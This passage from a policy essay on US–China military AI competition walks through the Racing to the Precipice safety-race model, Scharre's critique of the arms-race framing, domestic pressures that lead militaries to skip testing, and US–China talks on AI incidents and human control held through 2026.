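The best-known model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams racing to build the first extremely powerful AI. The teams represent AI developers, not the militaries that buy from them. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

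A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The arithmetic is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. Against this, it adds *ε* to the chance of a disaster if it wins, which costs *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost are equal at

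*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

unless *μ* is at least *en*, in which case every team chooses complete safety. For two teams with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the safety level is one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

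| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own | 67% | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer because losing is less bad for a team. A higher *μ* also makes it safer, because the outcome then depends more on skill and a team gains less by cutting precautions. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

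Surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes more chances to make up for it. If everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses a safety level of only its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of a disaster is 90 per cent. Teams that know they are nearly equal therefore have less room to be careful than a team with a comfortable lead. If the American and Chinese militaries are practically tied in the use of language models, this part of the model implies a high risk of disaster.

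Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in the RAND collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states do not know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race, she argues, could be safer because it would give them consistent expectations. The two arguments concern different kinds of ignorance, since Kreps is worried about false beliefs, while a team in *Racing to the Precipice* may lack information but never believes anything false about its rivals.

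The kind of information also matters. A state deciding whether to test needs to know whether its rival tests. News that the rival's model is almost as good as its own could make the state less careful. Two governments could therefore tell each other how they test without revealing how well their best models perform.

The winner-takes-all premise only partly fits military purchasing. In the race model, the first success ends the race. A military that fields a language model two months before its rival has an advantage only until the rival fields a similar one, and then both wait for the next release. The slower side still gets a useful tool. A disaster in the race model also leaves every team with nothing, while a military that finds a fault in its language model's summaries can usually return to an older version.

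The premise would fit better if a few weeks' lead could settle a war. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that even AGI could do this between nuclear powers. To disarm a well-prepared opponent, the attacker would have to find and destroy its nuclear forces at the first attempt, despite decoys, systems cut off from outside networks and other means of delivery. It would also have to do so without having tested the attack in reality. A short lead could still decide a smaller matter, such as who finds a submarine first during a blockade. In most purchases, though, *G* and *L* are much smaller than the stakes in *Racing to the Precipice*, so skipping tests is harder to justify.

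### Whether to call it an arms race

Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that states compete over military AI but are not in an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires unusually fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once. Their rivalry, not domestic politics, has to cause the growth, and the states must have comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at over 10 and sometimes as much as 25 per cent.

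Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on capabilities and policy, but they do not meet the one on spending. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition" over whose organisations can make use of the technology. At 1 per cent, doubling AI spending in a year would raise the Pentagon's total budget by only 1 per cent, far below Wallace's threshold.

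One reply is that military spending is a poor measure of a technology that private investors fund and that costs little to copy. A battleship fleet needed a large naval budget, but the Pentagon got models from four developers under contracts with ceilings of $200 million each. Scharre anticipated part of this reply, writing that private investment would make the total much larger but that most of it does not go into weapons. His answer is weaker now than it was in 2021, because the same commercial models have since entered Maven. Even so, the developers built them mainly for civilian customers and would have done so without a military rivalry.

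Another reply is to use a broader definition of an arms race. Scharre himself notes that scholars set different thresholds and that some set none. If rivals only have to arm in response to each other, the question is whether they are doing so. Their language suggests that they are. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race", and RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes a policy that treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The evidence from purchases is weaker. Hegseth's strategy does not name any rival system it is meant to counter, and Chinese tenders show what units wanted but seldom explain why they wanted it.

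Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which fits the evidence better because it does not depend on how much either state spends. He still agrees with the people he criticises that competition can produce a "race to the bottom" on safety, so the choice of term has limited bearing on testing. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that AI companies already cut corners on safety and security to keep up with one another, and that the consequences will grow as the models improve. This does not prove that militaries do the same, but a ministry that buys these models also gets any faults the developers missed.

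Scharre sees the phrase "arms race" as part of the danger. He argued in a 2019 article, which CNAS (2019) summarises, that countries risk more from rushing because they think they are in a race than from falling behind. His argument holds in the two-state game where both testing and both skipping are stable. If officials in one state keep announcing a race, the other state has reason to lower its estimate of the probability that the first will test. If that estimate falls below two thirds, it should stop testing too. Where *G* and *L* really are larger than *D*, more careful language would not change what either state does.

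### Haste that starts at home

In Scharre's most detailed example of skipped tests, the pressure came from the schedule and had little to do with a foreign rival. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests.

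A slow bureaucracy can still rush its tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Scharre also points out that militaries tolerate more accidents than most employers would. From 2006 to 2020, over 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. Officers who regard some accidents as unavoidable may put *D* lower than the public would.

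To add domestic pressure to the game, suppose an official gets a personal benefit worth 2 from fielding on time, such as a larger budget or a promotion. With *G* at 1, *L* at 4 and *D* at 2, fielding untested now brings the official 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, even if the rival is certain to test. The official therefore skips the tests whatever assurances the rival gives. Only a domestic change will prevent this, such as a rule that nobody gets credit for fielding a model until it has passed its tests.

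Hegseth's strategy creates incentives of this kind through its monthly reports on speed. The 30-day target runs from a model's commercial release, so American companies set the pace, and project leaders would face the same deadline even if China stopped buying military AI. Rivalry with China may still explain the strategy's political support, so the effects of rivalry and of these incentives are hard to separate.

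Suppliers earn more when ministries buy sooner, and pointing to a dangerous rival helps them sell. Politicians can use the same argument. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, attack those in office or win support for measures against a supposed risk. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, urges governments to look past industry hype and military narratives. In Britain, the supplier Palantir led a review for the ministry that recommended lighter scrutiny of new defence deals.

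Such warnings can be true even when the people giving them stand to profit, and Chinese developers are in fact close behind American ones. But a ministry should get its estimates of *G* and *L* from people who have nothing to sell, and ask them for *D* at the same time, because a supplier has much more reason to talk about a rival's progress than about the chance of an accident.

### Attempts at restraint

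Scharre compares the military competition for speed to high-frequency trading, in which automated systems have helped cause sudden market crashes. Regulators imposed automatic trading halts on everyone in the market, but no authority can impose similar limits on the United States and China, which would have to agree to them.

In February 2023 the United States published a legally non-binding political declaration on military AI. It asks states to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

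Three years later, in February 2026, the United States joined China in declining to support a non-binding set of principles at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries present, 35 supported the principles, but most of them have little influence on either rival's choice. In the two-state game, a third country's promise to test does not change *G* or *L*.

The two governments also disagree about where any rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that in late November China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role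 for the UN. That same month President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which leaves direct talks between the two governments as the remaining option.

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

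The two sides also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country.

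A warning channel could lead states to test less. Washington could use it to tell Beijing quickly that an attack was an accident, which could prevent retaliation and so lower the expected loss from accidents. If *G* and *L* are 4 and the channel lowers *D* from 5 to 3, both states would skip tests they would otherwise have carried out. The channel could also lead to more testing, because reports of real accidents may convince officials that they had put *D* too low. It is worth having in either case, since models that have passed every test will still sometimes fail.

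An exchange about testing would address the problem more directly. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better methods would shorten the tests, so a rival that skipped them would gain a smaller lead. Knowing each other's methods could also give two wary states some of the assurance they need, although it would not prove that either side had used them.

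Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account promised closer cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", which is broader and vaguer than Bessent's version.

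Neither government has explained how it would monitor the agreement, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do to be involved, since an officer who approves 1,000 targets in a few hours is involved in a sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

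Even a strict rule on human approval would not require anyone to test the model. If a commander decides from a summary that leaves out a hospital, a person has made the decision but the hospital is still in danger. The rule would mainly prevent accidents in which a machine starts an operation by itself, so it would lower *D* without reducing the advantage of fielding first.

A treaty on testing would be hard to verify. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a state's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel and set standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. This could work for AI built into a weapon, but it would be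 harder for a language model used both to write letters and to rank targets.

Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Either government could act before then without the other's consent. Scharre recommends that states publish some information about how they test, and that they pay for testers and test facilities, because a rival has more reason to believe a signal that costs money. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office give Chinese officials a reason to expect less US testing.
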